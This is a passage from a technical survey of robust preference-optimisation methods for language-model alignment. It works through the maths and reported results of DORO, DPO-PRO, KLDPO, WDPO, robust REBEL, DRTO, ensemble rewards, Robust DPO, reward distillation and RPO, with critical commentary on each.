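In the second step, the adversary can move a share $\rho$ of the total weight. It does the most damage by taking that weight from the pairs with the lowest losses and giving all of it to the pair with the highest loss. In a batch of ten at $\rho=0.2$, the weight of the highest-loss pair rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the weights of the two lowest-loss pairs drop to zero. In a batch of 100 at the same $\rho$, the highest-loss pair gets a weight of 0.21, which is 21 times its equal share. At $\rho=1$, the model trains on only one pair per batch.

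This hurts if that pair has the wrong label. In the batch from the discussion of DORO, eight pairs have a loss of 0.31, a hard but correctly labelled pair has a loss of 1.31, and a mislabelled pair has a loss of 3.05. The mislabelled pair supplies 25% of the total pull on the reward gaps with equal weights, and 55% at $\rho=0.2$. The method should help the hard pair, but that pair's share falls from 19% to 14% because its weight stays at 0.1.

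Working in batches also weakens the protection for rare prompts. Suppose one comparison in 10,000 concerns a rare kind of prompt and has a loss of 2, while the rest have a loss of 0.3. Over the whole dataset at $\rho=0.2$, the adversary puts a fifth of the weight on the rare comparisons, and the robust loss is 0.64. But 99% of batches of 100 contain no rare comparison, so the average robust loss across batches is only 0.30. Whatever the batch size, a sufficiently rare prompt will be missing from nearly every batch. This is hard to reconcile with Mandal and colleagues' bound on the difference between the two objectives, which is of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ and doesn't depend on how rare a prompt is.

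They compared the method with standard reward modelling by training Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, with standard errors from five runs.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.5 ± 0.2 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| $\rho=0.1$ | 96.6 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
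| $\rho=0.2$ | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| $\rho=0.4$ | 87.2 ± 2.6 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| $\rho=1.0$ | 60.6 ± 12.2 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 48.2 ± 9.2 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

At the best radius, $\rho=0.2$, the average score rose by 0.6 points, about one standard error of the difference. Reasoning rose by 4.6 points, about two standard errors. The clearest of the three changes is the 2.5-point drop on hard chat, which is more than three standard errors. Mandal and colleagues chose this radius using the same scores, which slightly biases the comparison in the robust model's favour.

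The collapse at larger radii looks more like unstable training than a steady drop in score caused by caution. A standard error of 8.7 over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 19 points between runs. In a separate table covering one run, the model with $\rho=1.0$ scored between 71% and 85% on every reasoning subset, so at least one run at that radius worked well. Training on one pair per batch probably makes the outcome depend heavily on which pairs come up.

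The method's second stage also makes the policy robust. The adversary picks the prompts on which the policy gets the least reward after the KL penalty. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward for a prompt, so the adversary's choice may depend on arbitrary offsets in the reward model. If the model scores two responses to a question about kettles 5 and 4, and two responses to a medical question 1 and 0, the adversary concentrates on the medical question even though the reward gap is 1 in both cases.

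The experiments used PPO with 5,000 training prompts. At $\rho=0.1$, the score rose from 66.9 to 68.1 on HHH-Alignment and from 59.9 to 61.6 on MT-Bench, two datasets outside the training distribution. At every larger radius, the MT-Bench score was slightly below standard PPO's, and the HHH-Alignment results were mixed.

A robust version of DPO avoids the problem of offsets because its loss compares responses to the same prompt. It raised the MT-Bench score from 61.1 to 64.4 at $\rho=0.4$. Accuracy on held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback also rose, from 60.9 with standard DPO to 64.5 at $\rho=1.0$. This is odd because worst-case training normally lowers average performance on familiar data. Perhaps standard DPO had not trained for long enough, and concentrating on high-loss pairs acted like a higher learning rate. Mandal and colleagues took their settings from earlier work with little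 tuning, so it would be useful to compare against standard DPO trained for longer or with a higher learning rate.

### Uncertainty about each label

DPO-PRO, by Kim and colleagues, puts a ball around each label, and the adversary can change only the probability that people prefer one response to the other. Kim and colleagues argue that developers control the prompts and responses and can collect more of them, but that uncertainty about human preferences remains however much data they have.

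Let $q$ be the estimated chance that people prefer $a$ to $b$, and let $g$ be the implicit reward gap in favour of $a$. If the true chance is $p$, the expected DPO loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(g)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-g)=-\log\sigma(-g)-p\,g,$$

because $\log\sigma(g)-\log\sigma(-g)=g$. The loss is a straight line in $p$, so the worst case is at one end of the allowed interval. The chi-squared constraint $(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q)$ gives the ends, and the worst probability is

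$$\hat p=\begin{cases}\max\{0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } g>0,\\[2pt] \min\{1,\;q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } g<0.\end{cases}$$

With $q=0.7$ and $\rho=0.1$, the square root is 0.145. The worst case is $\hat p=0.555$ if the model scores $a$ higher, in agreement with the label, and $\hat p=0.845$ if it scores $b$ higher. Either way, the adversary moves the preference away from the response the model scores higher.

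Substituting $\hat p$ into the loss gives the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-PRO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;\lvert g\rvert,$$

with a smaller coefficient if $\hat p$ reaches 0 or 1. The penalty grows with the size of the reward gap, whichever response the model favours, and its coefficient is largest when people are evenly split. Kim and colleagues describe it as a penalty on overconfidence. The model may be confident only where the preference data are.

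The absolute value in the penalty also makes the best gap exactly zero on nearly even pairs, because a small gap would increase the penalty more than it reduces the loss. At $\rho=0.1$ this happens for every $q$ between 0.35 and 0.65. The table gives the gaps that a flexible policy fits at that radius.

| Estimated preference $q$ | Worst case when the model favours $a$ | Gap under DPO | Gap under DPO-PRO |
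|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.445 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.555 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.805 | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.959 | 4.60 | 3.14 |

When each pair has a single yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1. Then $q(1-q)=0$, the interval shrinks to a point, the penalty vanishes and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. To make the method differ from DPO on such a dataset, developers must add information by averaging several annotators' votes, querying a language model repeatedly, or converting a reward model's scores into probabilities. Repeated queries measure only how consistent the judge is, so if it makes the same mistake every time, $q$ is still 0 or 1 and the mistake gets no penalty.

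Kim and colleagues also suggest smoothing single labels, for instance by treating a vote for $a$ as $q=0.9$. At $\rho=0.1$, the worst-case $q$ is 0.805 when the model agrees with the vote and 0.995 when it disagrees. The model therefore learns less from labels it already fits and treats a contradicted label as almost certain. Dr. DPO gives contradicted labels less weight, so isolated errors affect it less.

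### DPO-PRO in experiments

For the main test, Kim and colleagues used a reward model to estimate clean preferences on UltraFeedback. They mixed each preference with its opposite, using the formula for random flips, and trained Phi-3-mini on the result. A reward model and GPT-4o-mini then compared the trained model's responses with the dataset's preferred responses.

| Method | Reward model, 0% flipped | 30% | 60% | GPT-4o-mini, 0% flipped | 30% | 60% |
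|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

In the paper's own figures, both baselines did better than every version of DPO-PRO on both measures at a flip rate of 30%. This contradicts the paper's claim that DPO-PRO beats both at every noise level when the reward model is the judge.

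The penalty explains why DPO-PRO might perform poorly there. Random flips already pull each preference towards one half, and DPO-PRO pulls it further. If people truly prefer $a$ 90% of the time, 30% flips reduce the estimate to 0.66, and at $\rho=0.1$ the worst case is 0.51. The gap should be 2.20, but it is 0.66 under DPO and 0.04 under DPO-PRO. The ball extends only up to 0.81, so it doesn't contain the true preference of 0.9.

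DPO-PRO won at a flip rate of 60%, but at that rate most of the labels are wrong. A clean preference of 0.9 becomes 0.42, so a method that learns less from the data does less damage. Every noisy preference lies between 0.4 and 0.6, inside the range where the best gap at $\rho=0.1$ is zero. With perfect training, DPO-PRO with this $\rho$ would leave the reference policy unchanged. Its lead over DPO therefore shows the benefit of ignoring a reversed dataset. Few developers would knowingly use such a dataset, so the 30% setting is a more realistic test.

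The public health task concerns a programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health information to mothers by phone. Health workers can make only a limited number of live calls each week. A planner states a priority, such as young mothers with low incomes, and Llama-3-8B writes a reward function that guides who gets a call. It's hard to judge such a function by reading it, so Kim and colleagues simulated the calls each function would lead to and asked GPT-4o-mini which of two outcomes suited the request better. They repeated the query ten times per pair to get the soft preferences that DPO-PRO needs. The dataset had 9,500 pairs from 190 requests.

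| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| 30% | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

DPO-PRO had the lowest win rate without added label noise and the highest with it. But its win rate rose by almost 29 points when the labels got worse, which nothing in the method explains. Dr. DPO's rose by 15 points. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so these figures may reflect variation between training runs as much as robustness.

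Sample outputs illustrate the caution Kim and colleagues wanted. When asked to prefer young and elderly mothers, the DPO model wrote a function that also rewarded low education and low income. The DPO-PRO model's function left out income but still rewarded low education.

The comparisons with Dr. DPO may also have used the wrong loss. Kim and colleagues' appendix gives the Dr. DPO loss as $\beta'\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(\mathcal{L}/\beta')]$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the DPO loss on a pair. That formula gives more weight to high-loss pairs, whereas the actual Dr. DPO loss, $-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(-\mathcal{L}/\beta')]$, gives them less. If the experiments used the printed formula, the baseline was a standard DRO method mislabelled as Dr. DPO. The UltraFeedback runs also used batches of two pairs, which limits any method that reweights pairs within a batch.

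### Shifts between populations

Besides unusual prompts and uncertain labels, a third risk is that a model trained on one population's preferences will be used by another. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses this risk with two versions of DPO. (This Xu did not lead the work on DRPO.) Both versions place a ball around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. Kim and colleagues consider this broad kind of ball too cautious.

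KLDPO uses a KL ball and weights each pair in proportion to $\exp(\ell/\tau)$, where $\ell$ is the pair's DPO loss and $\tau$ is a temperature. Dr. DPO's weights have the same form with the sign of the exponent reversed. An adversary restricted to a KL ball around a dataset can only reweight the comparisons in it. If each pair has one label, the adversary can't reverse that label, even though a different population might. KLDPO can train against such a shift only if similar pairs in the data already have the opposite label.

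WDPO uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move and how far. Its adversary can therefore alter the comparisons themselves. The exact problem is intractable for language models, so the practical version adds a penalty to the average loss:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell(z_i)+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert\nabla_z\ell(z_i)\rVert^2}.$$

Here $z_i$ is a comparison and $\nabla_z\ell$ is how fast its loss changes with the input. The penalty favours policies whose loss changes little when the input changes slightly, which makes sense if users phrase the same request in different ways. Text is discrete, so the gradient has to be taken with respect to a numerical representation of it.

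Xu and colleagues trained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on preferences from the reward model ArmoRM, then tested them on different reward objectives. They report that both robust versions beat DPO when the objectives changed. They contrast their approach with Group Robust Preference Optimization, which raises the weight of whichever group of people has the highest loss. That method requires the groups to be defined in advance, but one wrong label in a large group can't gain much weight on its own.

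A theorem for a simple class of policies shows that the error in the fitted parameters shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ comparisons. Halving the error then takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. The error is the distance from the policy that is optimal for the robust loss with unlimited data, and the theorem doesn't cover how well that policy will serve a new population.

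### Regressing on rewards

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, find a gap in that proof. The proof shows that the loss converges for a fixed policy, then applies this result to the policy that training selects, which depends on the data. A valid proof has to cover all candidate policies at once. They give such a proof for their own method and prove a faster rate for the Wasserstein and KL balls, at which halving the error takes only four times as much data. They extend this rate to WDPO and KLDPO in their introduction, but present the extension to DPO as a conjecture in their conclusion.

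Their starting point is REBEL, an algorithm that replaces DPO's log loss with a regression. In each round the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, and a reward model or other scoring rule gives the difference between their rewards, $\Delta r$. The policy then minimises

$$(g-\Delta r)^2,$$

where $g$ is the implicit reward gap measured from the previous round's policy. The robust versions put a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball around the current batch and train on the worst distribution in it.

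The choice of ball affects which pairs gain weight. The next table uses the earlier batch of eight easy pairs, one hard pair and one mislabelled pair. Each ball's radius is set so that the mislabelled pair receives a weight of 0.30.

| Ball | Each easy pair | Hard pair | Mislabelled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total variation, radius 0.2 | 0.10 for six pairs, 0 for two | 0.10 | 0.30 |
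| KL, radius 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

In a chi-squared ball, weights rise linearly with the loss, so moderately hard pairs benefit most, whereas in a KL ball they rise exponentially and favour the most extreme pair. If a batch contains both hard pairs and mislabelled ones, the chi-squared ball puts more weight on the hard pairs for the same weight on the mislabelled ones.

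Sahu and Wells trained models with the methods on HelpSteer2, using preferences from ArmoRM, and tested them on a different dataset, HH. They counted a win when training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so the figures are preference accuracies and involve no judge.

| Base method and model size | No ball | Wasserstein | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
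| DPO, 1 billion | 72.1% | 73.5% | 74.1% | – |
| REBEL, 1 billion | 73.8% | 76.1% | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| DPO, 8 billion | 72.9% | 74.2% | 75.4% | – |
| REBEL, 8 billion | 75.0% | 76.9% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Every robust version beat its base method, by 1.3 to 2.5 points for DPO and 1.9 to 3.5 for REBEL. The reported margins of error are 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the individual gains are modest. The chi-squared version did best at both sizes. It was also the most stable in a smaller experiment with GPT-2, in which Sahu and Wells trained on a reward of one part anger to nine parts fear and then varied the mixture at test time.

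Errors in the reward can do more harm under REBEL's regression loss than under DPO. The pull of a contradicted label never exceeds one in DPO, but in REBEL it grows in proportion to the mismatch between $g$ and $\Delta r$, and the adversary then adds weight on top. Under a KL ball with a temperature of 4, for example, a pair that misses by three points gets 7.4 times the weight of a pair that misses by one, and has 22 times the total influence. The theory allows for noise in $\Delta r$ but assumes that it averages to zero for each pair, which is false when a reward model consistently overrates one kind of response.

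### Weights within a response

All of these methods give each comparison a single weight, however long its responses are. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) instead defines the ball over parts of a response. The method was designed for reasoning problems, where a small change in wording can make a model fail and one wrong step can spoil a long solution.

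DRTO builds on reinforced token optimisation (RTO), a form of PPO that rewards individual tokens using a model trained with DPO. DRTO cuts each response into as many as eight spans at points where the model gave its chosen token a probability below 5%, because such points often mark a new step in the reasoning. It averages the PPO loss within each span and reweights the spans inside a KL or chi-squared ball. The chi-squared version simplifies to the average loss plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ times its standard deviation across spans.

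A high loss means something different here than it does in DPO. Just after the policy has written its responses, the PPO loss on a token is the negative of its advantage, which estimates how much better that token was than the policy's usual choice. High-loss spans are therefore worse than usual according to the reward signal, and DRTO trains the policy hardest to avoid them. Wrong preference labels can still do harm by distorting the reward signal that determines which spans have a high loss.

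Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 mathematical problems and tested it on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). They also ran versions that treat each response as a single span.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | 73.2% | 18.0% | 26.3% |
| KL, whole responses | 76.8% | 18.6% | 26.3% |
| KL, spans | 77.3% | 18.8% | 26.3% |
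| Chi-squared, whole responses | 77.7% | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| Chi-squared, spans | 78.7% | 22.4% | 27.3% |

Most of the gain on GSM8K appears without spans, so they add little there. They matter on MATH-500 only for the chi-squared version, which scored 4.4 points higher than RTO. The standard error of such a difference is about 2.5 points with 500 problems, and each figure comes from a single training run.

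Coding results with Qwen3-8B were more mixed. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, accuracy rose from 37.8% with RTO to 40.5% with the KL version and 40.0% with chi-squared. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also reached 40.5%. On HumanEval, a set of short function-writing problems, accuracy fell from 87.8% with RTO to 85.4% with the KL version but rose slightly to 88.4% with chi-squared. Robust training lowered accuracy only slightly when Jin and colleagues trained and tested on the same benchmark, GSM8K: RTO scored 80.2%, the KL version 80.1% and chi-squared 79.8%.

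## Worst cases over the learned reward

Reweighting comparisons changes the reward only indirectly. Several groups instead let the adversary change the rewards directly, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward. Wu and colleagues claim that RM-DRO is an objective of this kind. The ordinary KL penalty also implies an adversary over rewards, but the reference policy determines how far that adversary can change them. The newer methods mostly try to set this limit from evidence about the reward.

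### The effective reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score of a response with a distribution $p$ over scores. An ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately, is one way to get such a distribution. The adversary may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$, but pays for the KL divergence between them:

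$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta_r\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

The price $\beta_r$ has the same role for the adversary as $\beta$ has for the policy. To solve the problem, let $Q^*$ be the distribution proportional to $p(r)\exp(-r/\beta_r)$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta_r\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta_r\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta_r\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[\exp(-r/\beta_r)\big].$$

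The last term does not depend on $Q$, and the first term on the right is zero only when $Q=Q^*$. The worst case is therefore

$$\tilde r=-\beta_r\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[\exp(-r/\beta_r)\big].$$

Developers can put this effective reward in place of the usual score and tune the policy as before.

Suppose four reward models score a response at 1 and a fifth scores it at −1. The mean is 0.60 and the minimum is −1. At $\beta_r=0.5$, the average of $\exp(-r/\beta_r)$ is $0.8e^{-2}+0.2e^{2}=1.586$, so the effective reward is $-0.5\ln1.586=-0.23$. The adversary raises the fifth model's weight from 20% to 93%.

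Hahami and colleagues also derive a version without the two minus signs, using a Bayesian argument that has no adversary. This version gives the same response a reward of 0.89, so disagreement raises the reward above the mean. As before, the choice of sign determines whether the reward shifts in the adverse or the favourable direction.

### Three ways to score an ensemble

Researchers already used three rules to combine the scores of an ensemble: take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are limits or approximations of the effective reward. When $\beta_r$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to move the weights and the result is the mean. As $\beta_r$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score. In between, expanding the logarithm gives

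$$\tilde r\approx\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta_r},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores. This is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. The table applies it to the five scores above, whose sample variance is 0.8.

| $\beta_r$ | Weight on the dissenting model | Effective reward | Variance approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
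| 1 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.9998 | −0.68 | −1.40 |

At $\beta_r=0.2$ the approximation is lower than the lowest of the five scores, and no weighted average of them can be that low. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this but still recommend the approximation as a default, because a small ensemble gives little information about the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

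Hahami and colleagues also set $\beta_r$ equal to the policy's $\beta$ for simplicity, while noting that the two need not be equal. With a fixed reward, $\beta$ determines how far the policy moves, but when the two are tied, it also affects which response the policy moves towards. Suppose one response has a normally distributed score with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a score known to be exactly 0.5. The first response has the higher effective reward only when $\beta$ is above 0.25. The paper reports no training experiment, so it provides no evidence for this or any other setting of $\beta_r$.

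The minimum over reward models also depends on the arbitrary level of each model's scores. Suppose one model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 10 and 11. The models disagree about which response is better, but the minimum rule returns 1 and 0, so the ranking comes entirely from the first model because its scores are lower. Measuring each model's scores relative to its own baseline for the same prompt removes this problem.

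### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble protects against label noise only if the noise makes its members disagree, and random flips can make them agree more. Suppose 90% of people prefer the better response on a certain kind of pair, and the reward model can pool 100 labels from similar pairs. The standard error of the fitted reward gap is $1/\sqrt{100\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that a label favours the better response.

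| Labels | Recorded preference | Fitted gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 20% flipped | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.23 |

Reward models trained on resampled versions of the noisy data would differ by about 0.23 points, less than with clean labels. They would all underestimate the true gap by about 1.15 points, five times their spread. The noise increases the spread relative to the estimated gap from 15% to 22%, but the true gap is still far outside the ensemble's range.

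Ensembles are less effective against a bias shared across the labels, such as a preference for fluent wrong answers. More data makes the members agree more closely on the wrong order, so the adversary has no differing score to put weight on. Ensembles work best against isolated flipped labels that a large network memorises. If each member trains on a different part of the data, only some of them learn a given flip, and the difference between their scores reveals it.

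Hahami and colleagues stress that the effective reward is only as informative as the distribution behind it. They recommend recording annotators' confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability. Recording confidence should help separate close calls from clear ones. The case for the Brier score is weaker, since the usual log loss also favours accurate probabilities when the labels carry that information.

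### Penalties based on comparison counts

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, derive the uncertainty from the number of comparisons. Their method, Robust DPO, allows the true reward of each response to differ from the estimate $\hat r(y)$ by at most $\kappa(y)$. Every response has its own interval, so the worst case is always the lower end, and the best policy is

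$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)-\kappa(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This equals the ordinary optimal policy multiplied by $\exp(-\kappa(y)/\beta)$ and rescaled, so developers can adjust an existing DPO model without retraining it.

To find $\kappa$, Ahmed and colleagues treat the responses to a prompt as points in a network, joined by the number of times people compared them. The graph Laplacian $L$ is a matrix that has each response's total number of comparisons on the diagonal and minus the count for each pair elsewhere. With $L^\dagger$ as its pseudo-inverse, the penalty is

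$$\kappa(y)=\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{L^\dagger_{yy}},$$

where $\rho$ depends on the number of responses, the range of rewards and the desired confidence. If people compared $a$ with $b$ 100 times and $b$ with $c$ only 4 times, the second square root is 0.18 for $a$, 0.17 for $b$ and 0.33 for $c$. The policy therefore avoids $c$ unless its estimated reward is clearly higher.

Flipped labels don't change the counts, so noise moves the centre of the intervals but not their width. The guarantee that the intervals contain the true reward assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for that reward. With 20% of labels flipped at random, this assumption fails, and the intervals shrink around the wrong values as comparisons accumulate.

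The formula also leaves the DPO policy unchanged on the most common kind of preference dataset, where each prompt has only two responses. $L^\dagger$ gives both responses the same value, however often people compared them, and equal penalties cancel when the probabilities are rescaled.

Ahmed and colleagues tested Robust DPO in a small grid world with uneven coverage, doubling the randomness of the environment at test time. Robust DPO earned a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and broke the safety constraints 73% less often. For the language-model test, they replaced the counts with an ambiguity score based on the DPO model's own probabilities. With Qwen2.5-0.5B on HH, preference accuracy was 58% before and after the adjustment, with an interval of 48% to 67%. The average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses rose from 21.97 to 23.05. A method meant to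 make the policy less confident would more likely narrow this gap, though Ahmed and colleagues count the increase as a success.

### Distilling a family of reward models

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) starts from two weaknesses of DPO on datasets with one label per pair. The gap in implicit reward that minimizes the loss is infinite at every $\beta$, and the loss doesn't determine where the probability goes. A policy can reach the minimum by giving the rejected response a vanishing probability and moving nearly all the probability to texts outside the dataset. If the label is flipped, the better response gets the vanishing probability.

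Their remedy is to fit an explicit reward model first, then train the policy to match its reward differences, using the same squared-error loss as REBEL but on a fixed dataset. This makes the target finite and can also correct an isolated flipped label. If the reward model has learned from similar pairs that the better response should score one point higher, the policy is trained towards that difference even where the recorded label is wrong. If the reward model had instead memorised the wrong label, the policy would learn the same error.

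To allow for a poor reward model, Fisch and colleagues use a family $\mathcal{S}$ of them and maximise

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]\Big\}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Subtracting the reference policy's reward removes the arbitrary offsets between reward models. The adversary has to pick one reward model for the whole policy, whereas the minimum rule for ensembles can pick a different one for each response. Suppose one reward model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. The minimum rule gives both responses 0, but a policy that chooses each half the time has an expected reward of 0.5 under either model.

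The family of reward models has to be large enough to contain a good approximation to the true reward. If it is too large, any change from the reference policy will lower the reward under some member, so the policy will stay close to the reference. Fisch and colleagues therefore want the smallest family that contains a reasonable reward model. Even a large family may not contain one if every member is trained on the same biased labels.

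Each reward model $r$ has its own optimal policy $\pi_r$. According to a theorem in the paper, the solution is the $\pi_r$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)$. This can fail for a finite list of reward models. In the example with opposite scores, suppose $\beta=0.5$ and the reference policy gives each response half the time. Each optimal policy then gives the response its model scores higher 88% of the time, and the two policies are equally close to the reference. Either one scores −0.54 on the objective in the worst case, while the reference policy scores zero. The theorem holds if the family includes every weighted average of its members. In the example, the equal average of the two models scores both responses 0.5, so its optimal policy is the reference policy.

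The practical loss matches the policy to whichever reward model it fits best and adds a multiple of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Even with a single reward model, the added term has a robust interpretation because it corresponds to a family of rewards close to that model. Fisch and colleagues also add the term to DPO, where it corresponds to a family of rewards that fit the labels almost as well as the best one.

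They tested the methods on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with a length bias introduced deliberately. An "oracle" reward model relabelled the comparisons, and they selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For the ensemble, they trained five reward models on subsets with different shares of wins for the longer summary. They report that distillation, particularly the pessimistic kind, did significantly better than DPO and a variant called IPO on biased data, and about as well on unbiased data.

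This supports the method when the choice of pairs is biased, but the experiment contains no wrong labels, since the oracle that labelled the pairs also judged the results. Developers also need to know which bias to vary when they design the ensemble. If annotators had wrongly preferred long summaries, selecting balanced subsets would have weakened the link between length and preference but kept many of the wrong labels.

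### An adversary that becomes an imitation loss

Up to a constant, the term $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ is the loss for imitating responses from the reference policy. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reach a similar loss without listing any reward models. (This Liu did not lead the study of reference policies.) Their adversary may choose any reward in a broad class but pays for contradicting the labels. The policy maximises

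$$\min_r\Big\{\eta_r\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry log loss, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline policy and $\eta_r$ controls how much the adversary gains from lowering the policy's advantage over the baseline. The adversary can lower the reward of a response that nobody compared at no cost, while a response with many favourable labels is expensive to mark down.

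The derivation takes three steps:

1. Swap the maximum over policies and the minimum over rewards. This is valid under certain conditions, for example if the class of rewards is convex.
2. Solve for the policy. The best value of $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is $\beta\log Z(x)$, which leaves $\eta_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\beta\log Z(x)-r]+\mathcal{L}(r)$ to minimise.
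3. Write the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, as in DPO. The terms in $Z(x)$ cancel, and the remaining part with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant.

The result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}(\pi)=\eta_r\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[-\log\pi(y\mid x)]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi),$$

which is the DPO loss plus a supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO) and use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline.

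They illustrate it with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which the first beats the second. DPO gives the second response no probability but may divide the probability between the first and third in any way. The imitation loss puts all of it on the first. If the annotator had made a mistake, it would put all the probability on the second. When preferred responses are the baseline, a flipped label affects both the DPO and imitation terms, and the pull to imitate the wrong response doesn't fade the way the DPO gradient does.

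Liu and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall against any policy well covered by the data shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The bound contains a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. At $R=4$, this factor is about 3,100. The bound also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model under the true reward. Systematic errors make the labels contradict the true reward, so the adversary incurs a penalty for choosing it. They report that RPO consistently beat DPO in experiments based on two training recipes for the Zephyr chat models, including on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.

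### Regret in place of value

Maximising the worst-case reward can make a policy too cautious, because it counts losses that no policy could have avoided. If the true rewards for a prompt are all one point lower than the estimates, every policy earns a point less and the best choice stays the same. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore minimises the worst-case regret, where regret is how much less the policy earns than the best policy under the same true rewards. The method, DRRO, lets the adversary change a prompt's scores by at most $\delta$ in total.

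To minimise the policy's reward, the adversary takes the whole budget from the most likely response. The worst-case value is

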